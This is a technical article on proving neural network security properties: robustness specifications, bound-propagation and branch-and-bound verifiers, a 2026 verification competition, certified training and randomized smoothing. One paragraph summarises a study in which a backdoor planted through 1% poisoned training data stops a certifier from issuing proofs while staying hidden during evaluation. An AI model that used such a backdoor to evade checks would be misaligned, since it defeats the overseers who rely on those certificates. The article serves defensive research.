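# What formal verification can prove about the security of learned models

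## What does it mean to prove something about a learned model?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise written requirement, called a specification. It grew out of work on program logic in the late 1960s, and the aviation industry now uses it to check flight software, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021). A learned model is a function whose numerical weights come from training on data, so no programmer wrote down how it should behave. Proofs about such models are newer. The first verifier for neural networks dates from 2010, and its makers demonstrated it only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units, according to *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017).

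A learned model's security can fail because someone alters the model's inputs, someone tampers with its training data, or the code that trains or runs it is wrong. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made this division in his workshop slides *Provably Secure Machine Learning* (2017), under the heading "What To Prove?". Each kind of failure requires a different theorem about a different object.

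### Testing and proof

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a label. A neural network classifier computes the label in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output, and it computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. If x₁ is the larger input, the first term is x₁ − x₂ and the sum is x₁. Otherwise the first term is 0 and the sum is x₂. These two cases cover every pair of real numbers, which proves that the network always returns the larger of its two inputs.

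Bollig also prints a network of the same shape with less tidy weights. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9), and 92.79 on (4, 93), but about 10.06 on (−10, −20), where the larger number is −10. Someone who ran only the first three tests might well conclude that this network too finds the larger number, with a small error.

Testing covers only a sample of cases, and an attacker can pick one that nobody tested. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that a tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, whereas security requires knowing that at most n exist. Defences that passed testing have repeatedly failed against stronger attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites one team that circumvented 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

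A proof covers every case in a stated set, even an infinite one, because it reasons about the set as a whole. But someone has to state the set and the property mathematically. Bollig observes that nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. People can write down the requirement that the label stay the same when the image changes slightly. Most guarantees in this field therefore concern whether an answer is stable, and only indirectly whether it is true.

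### Three specifications

A model with weights θ gives input x the label f(x, θ). Training is a procedure A that turns a dataset D into weights, so θ = A(D). Code is a program P that someone wrote to carry out f or A on a real machine. In the formulas below, ∀ means "for every" and ⟹ means "implies".

Input robustness is a property of a finished model:

(1) ∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ f(x′, θ) = f(x, θ)

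In words, the model gives the same label to every input x′ within distance ε of x. When this holds, no test-time attack (a change to the input of a finished model) can alter the label of x while staying within ε. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses a stricter version that puts the true label y on the right-hand side. This excludes a model that satisfies (1) by giving the same wrong label to x and every input within ε of it.

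The meaning of a distance or radius depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. If an attacker changes the brightness of a two-pixel image from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.53, 0.46), the infinity norm of the change is 0.04, the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Under the infinity norm, the images within ε of x fill a square centred on x. Under the Euclidean norm, they fill a disc that fits inside the square. A proof for the square therefore covers the disc, but a proof for the disc does not cover the square's corners, which lie at a Euclidean distance of √2 · ε from the centre. This gap widens with the number of pixels. For a 28 × 28 image, which has 784 pixels, the corners lie 28ε away.

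Poisoning robustness is a property of a training procedure together with a dataset:

(2) ∀D′: D′ differs from D by at most k changes ⟹ f(x, A(D′)) = f(x, A(D))

In words, whichever k training examples an attacker tampers with, the resulting model still gives x the same label. The number k is the poisoning budget, and the tampering is a training-time attack. The property must also define what counts as a change. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between altering up to a set number of examples within limits, removing them, and replacing them with anything. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) instead lets the attacker alter every example in the dataset, each by a small amount.

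Formula (2) also treats A as a function, with one output for each dataset. Ordinary training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so the same dataset can lead to different models. Sosnin and colleagues therefore assume that the starting weights, data order and settings such as the learning rate are the same with and without the attack, and note that their certificates are valid only under those assumptions.

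Code correctness is a property of a program:

(3) ∀u: P(u) = F(u)

Here F is the function that the program should compute. The input u is an image if F is the classifier and a dataset if F is the training procedure. A weaker version is only that, for every u, the program never reads memory out of bounds. Proving this doesn't show that the output is correct, but it rules out a class of bug that attackers have long exploited in ordinary software.

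| Specification | What varies | What stays fixed | Outside the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input robustness (1) | the input, within ε of x | the weights θ | where θ came from; whether the program computes f |
| Poisoning robustness (2) | the dataset, within k changes of D | the input x and the procedure A | changes to x; whether the program carries out A |
| Code correctness (3) | everything the program can receive | the program P and the function F | whether F is a safe function to compute |

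### Why none of them implies another

Two contrived training procedures show that neither input robustness nor poisoning robustness implies the other. Suppose that training returns a model that assigns every input the label of the first example in the dataset. This model satisfies (1) at every x and for every ε because its output never varies, but an attacker who relabels that one example changes every prediction. Now suppose that training ignores the data and always returns the same weights. Then (2) holds for every k because poisoning cannot change the model, but a tiny change to one pixel may still change the model's prediction.

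Experiments have produced something close to the first case. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger was designed to make the model so unstable that a certifier could no longer prove (1) for that input, rather than to cause a wrong label. Without a proof, the system has to fall back on a human or some other substitute. Poisoning 1% of the training data cut the share of predictions with a proof by up to 95 percentage points, and the backdoor stayed hidden during evaluation. The proofs from the evaluation remained valid, because each concerned the neighbourhood of one clean image, and an image with the trigger in it is a different starting point.

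Input robustness gives some protection against backdoors. If the trigger is a small change in the norm that the proof uses, a model that satisfies (1) at a clean image will give the same label when the trigger is added. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes this point and adds that the protection does not extend to semantic or physical triggers, such as a pair of sunglasses in a photograph of a face.

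Code correctness is independent of both (1) and (2). A program that implements the training procedure perfectly will still train a poisoned model from poisoned data, as its specification requires. Conversely, (1) and (2) are theorems about the mathematical objects f and A. If the program that runs the model has an indexing error, it computes a different function, and neither theorem applies to it.

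*FullCert*, by Lorenz and colleagues, combines the first two into a stronger statement, that f(x′, A(D′)) = y for every combination of a permitted dataset D′ and a permitted input x′. Setting D′ = D gives input robustness, and setting x′ = x gives poisoning robustness. Proving (1) and (2) separately does not prove the combined statement, because neither covers an attacker who tampers with the training data and then also alters the input, as in a backdoor attack. The combined statement still assumes that the code is correct.

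### Threat models and the NIST taxonomy

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change. In a proof, the changes the attacker can make become the set that follows "for every". *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), for example, describes two threat models in which the size of each pixel's change does not matter. In the first, the attacker can rewrite up to k pixels anywhere in the image, and in the second, everything inside one rectangle of w × h pixels. A proof for small changes to all pixels covers neither. Steinhardt's slides describe proofs as giving "absolute security", but only for a given threat model.

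The attacker's knowledge matters much less. NIST's taxonomy separates white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none and may only be able to send queries. This distinction is important for a test, because an attacker who knows less may miss a failure that one who knows more would find. But a proof of (1) covers every input in the set, so knowing the weights doesn't help an attacker who is confined to that set.

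Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They call a test-time attack evasion. It happens at deployment and requires control of the test data. Poisoning happens during training, and the form called data poisoning requires control of some of the training data. Input robustness addresses evasion within ε, and poisoning robustness addresses data poisoning within k. Vassilev and colleagues say backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. None of the three specifications addresses privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model.

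The taxonomy does not match the formulas exactly. It includes model poisoning, in which the attacker edits the weights directly, as a dishonest supplier could. Formula (2) does not cover this because it varies only the dataset, but one can still check (1) on the weights received. The taxonomy also has no separate class for implementation bugs. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the source code among the attacker's capabilities, but they leave out design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an attacker, and they assign attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. Using the taxonomy as a checklist of things to prove would therefore miss most of what (3) is for.

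### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification. It can return one of three results: the property holds, the property fails (usually with a counterexample), or the answer is unknown. When the verifier proves that the property holds, the result is a certificate, which is a guarantee backed by a proof for one model, one prediction or one program. Certificates of input robustness usually cover a single prediction. When researchers report that some percentage of a test set is certifiably robust, they are counting separate theorems, one for each certified image, and using the count to estimate how the model will perform on unchecked images. This statistical estimate fails if the later images come from a different source, even though every theorem remains true.

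A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that always returns "could not tell" is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Security depends on soundness, so most tools keep it and give up some completeness. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of a vulnerability, because the model may be robust and the method too coarse to prove it. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) reports that incomplete methods often produce vacuous guarantees for robust models.

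Soundness depends on a trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted, such as the compiler, the hardware and the program that checks the proof. Urban and Miné point out that a tool may be sound only for an idealised machine, such as one that computes with exact real numbers instead of rounding. They ask that tools make such limits explicit.

Their example from aviation shows how engineers can shrink the trusted base by combining proofs. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves like its source code. The proof assumes that the source has no undefined behaviour, which means operations whose result the C language does not define, such as an out-of-bounds read. Another tool, Astrée, can prove that the source never performs such operations, so the compiler's proof no longer depends on an unchecked assumption about the source. Both tools prove code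 correctness, CompCert in the strong version and Astrée in the weak one.

Completeness is harder to achieve, and how hard depends on what is being verified. Urban and Miné note that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, so a verifier for code has to give up full automation, generality or completeness. Feed-forward ReLU networks are simpler than programs because they contain no loops. Bollig shows how to translate one, layer by layer, into a formula built from sums, comparisons and quantifiers over the real numbers, and an algorithm can decide every such formula. A complete verifier for input robustness is therefore possible in principle, at least for norms that such formulas can express, including the infinity norm. The obstacle in practice is running time, because the problem is NP-complete and the time taken by every known method can grow exponentially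 with the size of the network. Poisoning robustness is harder still to prove, since the proof has to cover every forward and backward pass of the training run as well as the prediction.

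## How can one prove that no small change to an input will change a model's answer?

A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The margin at an input x is the score of the correct label minus the highest of the other scores. The model is robust at x if the margin stays above zero for every input within distance ε of x. A verifier therefore looks for the smallest margin among these inputs, or at least for a positive number that the margin never falls below.

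An attack bounds the smallest margin from above by searching for an input with a low margin. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks and verifiers as approaching the same quantity from two sides. Many verifiers run an attack first, because a single input with a negative margin proves that a small change can change the model's answer.

A network with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work. It has two ReLU units:

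h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

These units are also the scores of the two labels, so the margin of the first label is h₁ − h₂. At the input (1, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the margin is 1 and the network returns the first label. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate of the input by up to ε, which means the change is at most ε in the infinity norm.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each number in the network. At radius 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. So x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Because it is always positive, the label is the same for every input within that radius.

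In a larger network, the algorithm repeats the same step at every layer. To find the lowest value a unit can receive, it multiplies each positive weight by the lowest value of its input and each negative weight by the highest value. According to Li and colleagues, the computation needed for l layers of w units grows in proportion to l·w², as does the computation needed to run the network.

The method fails at radius 0.3. There h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.6, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.2, which is too low to prove that the answer stays the same. The true minimum is 0.4. The bound is too low because h₁ reaches its lowest value only at (0.7, 0.3) and h₂ reaches its highest only at (1.3, 0.3). No single input has both values of x₁, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could vary independently. In a deep network this error builds up from layer to layer.

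### Linear bounds

Linear bound methods keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. At radius 0.3, x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ exactly. The other unit is harder. Its incoming value z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and ReLU bends at zero, so no straight line matches it over that range. But the line that joins its two end points, 0.5z + 0.3, never falls below it. Putting this line in place of h₂ gives

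h₁ − h₂ ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − (0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.3) = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.2

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.1. This is positive, so the linear bound proves that no allowed change to the input changes the model's answer, which the interval bound could not prove.

The line is a relaxation, a simpler description that includes every true behaviour and possibly some false ones. It allows h₂ to be 0.3 when z is 0, although the real unit returns 0. Because of this slack, the bound is 0.1 instead of 0.4.

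A unit that raises the margin needs a line below ReLU instead of above it, and when z can have either sign, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. The choice of α affects how tight the final bound is, so the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Linear bounds take more computation than intervals, and according to Li and colleagues, that computation grows as l·w³.

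### Branch and bound

At radius 0.4 the linear bound fails too, giving −0.2 when the true minimum is 0.2. Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Here the natural cases are that h₂ is active (above zero) and that it is inactive.

If h₂ is inactive, the margin is just x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If h₂ is active, it equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the margin is

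(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂

This is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so the margin never falls below 0.2. The same argument at radius 0.3 gives a lower bound of 0.4.

The split would not have been enough without the algebra, which cancels x₁ in the active case and so stops the calculation from treating x₁ as if it could take two different values at once. Without that cancellation, interval arithmetic on the active case at radius 0.3 would still subtract 0.6 from 0.4 and return −0.2.

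| Radius | Interval bound | Linear bound | Branch and bound (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

For this network the three bounds are 1 − 4ε, 1 − 3ε and 1 − 2ε, as long as ε is at most 0.5. Intervals therefore prove the prediction robust for any radius below 0.25, linear bounds for any radius below about 0.33, and branch and bound for any radius below 0.5. Beyond 0.5 the prediction really is vulnerable, since the input (0.5, ε) has a negative margin. So the certified radius, which is the size of change up to which a prediction is guaranteed not to change, depends on the method as well as on the network. (These calculations also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round.)

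A verifier can also split the input ranges. At radius 0.3, cutting the range of x₁ at 1 produces two smaller boxes, and plain interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 0.1 in each. This works well when there are few inputs. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For images, verifiers usually split on ReLU units instead.

Units that are active throughout the box, such as h₁ at radius 0.3, need no split. If k units can be either active or inactive within the box, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. A good verifier examines far fewer, because a bound that is positive after two or three splits also proves every case that includes those splits. The quality of the linear bounds and the order of the splits largely determine whether the search finishes in seconds or takes too long to be practical.

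### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the question is whether any input in the set breaks the specification, and a computer can check a proposed input by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

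One can show that verification is hard by encoding a logic problem called 3-SAT as a network. In 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, one is given a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c" and asked whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode such problems, each with one hidden layer containing one unit per clause and two per variable.

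Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. For the clause "a or not b or c", the unit max(1 − a − (1 − b) − c, 0) equals 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A fractional input such as 0.5 could be a problem because it is neither true nor false, so the second output, y₂, is the sum of max(x, 0) − max(2x − 1, 0) over all the variables x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

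The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some permitted input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The permitted inputs are those within 0.5 of the point (0.5, 0.5, …) in the infinity norm, which is the same kind of set that appears in a robustness proof. A verifier that always finished quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

Even approximate certification is hard. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would. One nearby input that changes the model's answer is enough to refute robustness, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that no such input exists.

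These results describe the worst case, and some networks can be much easier to verify. Four tools solved all 100 of the competition's puzzle networks, which encode formulas with up to 100 variables.

### Solvers and the ACAS Xu networks

Some of the first exact methods translated the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming does this with one extra variable per undecided unit, which can only be 0 or 1. For h₂ at radius 0.3, with incoming value z and switch a, the constraints are

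h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ 0.6a, h₂ ≤ z + 0.6(1 − a)

If a is 1, these constraints force h₂ to equal z. If a is 0, they force h₂ to be 0. The solver then minimises h₁ − h₂. It begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. Adding the two upper limits on h₂ then gives 2h₂ ≤ z + 0.6, or h₂ ≤ 0.5z + 0.3, the same line that the linear bound used. The solver then branches on a = 0 and a = 1. Mixed-integer programming is thus another form of branch and bound, with more computation in each branch.

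Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. It starts with an assignment of values that may violate some of the ReLU equations, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only if repeated repairs fail. This avoids many of the splits that a case-by-case search would make.

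Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Listing every combination of active and inactive units would produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases per network.

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. This makes it possible to specify aspects of correct behaviour, which is rarely feasible for images. Ten properties each restrict what a network may advise in a particular region of the inputs. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 verification tasks.

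The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per task, three tools solved all 186 tasks. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. One of them, PyRAT, finished many tasks in one to three seconds.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Verification now works on larger networks partly because the algorithms have improved and partly because researchers train networks to make the proofs easier.

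Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. With two labels and margin m, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Training a robust model would ideally reduce the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss within distance ε of each example, but calculating it exactly is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training runs an attack on each example and trains on the input that the attack finds. The attack may miss the worst input, so this reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training reduces an upper bound, which it calculates from a lower bound on the margin.

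In the two-input network at radius 0.3, the loss at the original input is 0.31 and the true worst-case loss is 0.51. An attack that stopped at (1.2, 0.2) would find a margin of 0.6 and a loss of 0.44. Interval bounds show only that the margin is at least −0.2 and the loss is at most 0.80. Certified training changes the weights to lower this upper bound on the loss. When it succeeds, intervals alone may be enough to prove the prediction robust.

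Interval bounds have worked best for training networks, even though they are among the loosest. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and therefore harder to optimise. However, training with intervals alone restricts the network so much that its ordinary accuracy suffers.

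Recent methods therefore mix the two losses. One of them, MTL-IBP, multiplies the interval loss by α and the adversarial loss by 1 − α, then adds them. The best α depends on the radius. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) set α to 0.004 for small changes to images and to 0.5 for changes four times as large. The mixed loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the final guarantee, which comes from a verifier that checks the network after training.

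De Palma's results also show how much accuracy a network can lose when it is trained to be certifiable. He compared networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. He used a radius of 2/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversarially trained network classified 88.23% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.26% under a strong set of attacks. The verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, could certify 1.2% of the first 500 images. A network with certified training had lower accuracy, 81.55% on unaltered images and 70.71% under attack, but the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500.

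The adversarially trained network may well be robust on most of the images where the attacks failed, but nobody has proved it. Certified training closed most of the gap between the images that withstood the attacks and those proved robust, but it lowered standard accuracy by about seven points. At radius 8/255 the drop was much larger, from 78.16% with adversarial training to 55.13% with certified training. The verifier certified none of the first 500 images for the adversarially trained network and 35.8% of them for the network with certified training.

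### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In 2026 its organisers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related tasks. The networks included image classifiers, aircraft controllers, a malware classifier and a model that predicts power flows in an electricity grid.

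A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. Because verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, the organisers deduct 150 points for each one. They scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which stops benchmarks with many tasks from dominating the total.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track and settled 3,164 of the track's 3,373 tasks, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,813.6 and 1,725.5.

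The winner thus settled about 94% of the tasks, but verifiers may not settle the same share of other questions about neural networks, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the networks and time limits and often select tasks for difficulty. For one set of image classifiers, they removed every image that basic linear bounds could verify.

The certified-training benchmark gives a better idea of what a user could expect, because its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks he had trained with MTL-IBP, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer convolutional network, and TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 images in 200 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at the stated radius.

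| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

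An image on which the verifier timed out may or may not be robust, so the share of images that the first network in the table classifies both correctly and robustly lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wide version, it lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy but could be the more robust of the two, because the verifier timed out on too many images to settle the comparison.

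At 8/255, a faster verifier would hardly help. Even if every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the CNN-7's certified accuracy would rise only to 36.83%. For most of the other images that the network classifies correctly, there is a small change to the image that changes its answer. Progress at this radius has to come from different networks or better training.

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (4.99%) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, they ran for about 830 hours without producing an answer. For the competition, Kaulen drew ten tasks per network, three of which had timed out in his own runs. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then tries linear bounds, also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing because it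 does no branching.

### Stronger results and their limits

Other published networks do better on some of these measures. In De Palma's comparison of published results, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39%, almost five points above the competition's best network. Its architecture guarantees that no score changes by more than ε when every input value changes by at most ε. The correct label's score can then fall by at most ε and another label's can rise by at most ε, so a margin above 2ε proves, without any search, that the answer will not change. De Palma notes that additional generated training data can improve SortNet further. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies only 56.94%, compared with 66.04% in the table, and its standard accuracy is 67.72%.

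During certified training, De Palma's own method has the network imitate the internal activations of an adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet this gave 43.78% standard and 27.88% certified accuracy, both slightly higher than the competition's CNN-7 achieved. The wide CNN-7 still has the highest certified accuracy of the three. De Palma found that imitating the other network's output scores worked less well than imitating its activations. Melis and colleagues found the opposite with a design that keeps the interval loss separate from the imitation. Imitating the outputs raised their certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over imitating activations.

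Many published figures probably overstate somewhat how often these networks would earn a certificate on new images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers commonly use results on the test images to choose training settings, such as the learning rate. They did the same in their main experiments to keep their numbers comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using separate images to choose the settings. The results on the test images were worse in every case. De Palma also tuned on the test images.

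Kaulen and colleagues also tuned older methods as carefully as newer ones and found much smaller differences than earlier papers had reported. They concluded that progress had stalled at a radius of 8/255, and the published figures support this. Plain interval training had reached 34.97% certified accuracy by 2021, according to De Palma's comparison, and the competition's CNN-7 reached 35.49% in 2026. At 2/255, plain interval training has reached 56.18%, almost ten points less than the competition's network. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius, which would explain why a different architecture leads there.

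Verification also takes a long time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours of verification to evaluate the networks that their search produced with MTL-IBP at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds they needed 208 hours, and the comparison between methods came out the same. They recommend that researchers train networks that can be verified quickly instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

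All the networks in the table are small by current standards. The largest in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its tasks, and Vibecheck proved 16. But these proofs are more limited than the size of the network suggests. The tasks allow changes to anywhere from one randomly chosen pixel to all of them, and a proof for one pixel does not cover an attacker who changes a different one. Ladner and colleagues do not state how far each pixel may change, so the 18 proofs cannot be compared with the certified accuracies at 2/255 or 8/255. Methods that add random noise to the input can handle networks of this size more easily, but their guarantees are statistical.

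## What can a statistical guarantee offer for models too large to verify exactly?

Randomized smoothing gives robustness guarantees for classifiers of any size or design. It uses only the labels that the original classifier, called the base classifier, returns on many noisy copies of an input. Unlike in exact verification, the computation therefore grows only with the computation needed to run the network. In their 2020 survey, Li and colleagues list smoothing methods as the only ones that scale to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. However, the user has to deploy a different classifier, which takes a vote among the base classifier's labels, and accept a small probability that a certificate is wrong.

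To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the base classifier f on the result, and repeats this many times. In theory, g(x) is the label that f would return most often over infinitely many repetitions. Colour values here run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 nearly hides the picture. A small change to x shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The new distribution mostly overlaps the old one, so the share of copies that f assigns to each label cannot change much.

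### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the image can move before the vote can change. Suppose that f returns label A on noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and returns each other label with probability at most pB, where pB is no larger than pA. Then g returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

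R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 2.33 for p = 0.99 and −2.33 for p = 0.01. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B, because pB is then 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the centre of the noise cloud by δ. We know only that f returns A on at least a share pA of the original cloud, so we look for the worst classifier consistent with that fact, the one that returns A least often on the moved cloud.

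This classifier can return B on a share 1 − pA of the original cloud. The damage is greatest when it returns B at the points whose probability density rises by the largest factor when the cloud shifts by δ. For Gaussian noise, those are the points farthest out in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, and returns A on the near side and B on the far side.

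Now only the position along δ matters, and the probability of A on the moved cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example above, the cut is 1.16 away from x. If the attacker moves the image by 1, about 63% of the cloud is still on A's side. At 1.16, the centre of the cloud reaches the cut and the vote is tied. Every other classifier with the same pA gives A at least as high a probability after the same move.

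The flat cut is a possible classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone. A real network may well be robust beyond R, but proving this takes more information about the network than its vote shares under one kind of noise. Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same procedure.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm first runs f on about 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label. It then draws n new copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and counts how often f returns that label. From the count it calculates a lower bound L on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001. It uses 1 − L as the upper bound on pB. If L is above one half, the algorithm returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L); otherwise it abstains.

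More copies give a larger radius even when the vote share is the same. Let σ be 0.5 again. If 99 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound on pA is about 0.911 and the radius is 0.67. If 9,900 of 10,000 agree, the bound is about 0.987 and the radius is 1.11, close to the 1.16 that a pA of exactly 0.99 would give.

The number of samples also limits the radius. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ, which is the maximum even for a classifier that returns A on every input. The maximum is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 4.3σ with a million, so certifying much larger changes requires more noise.

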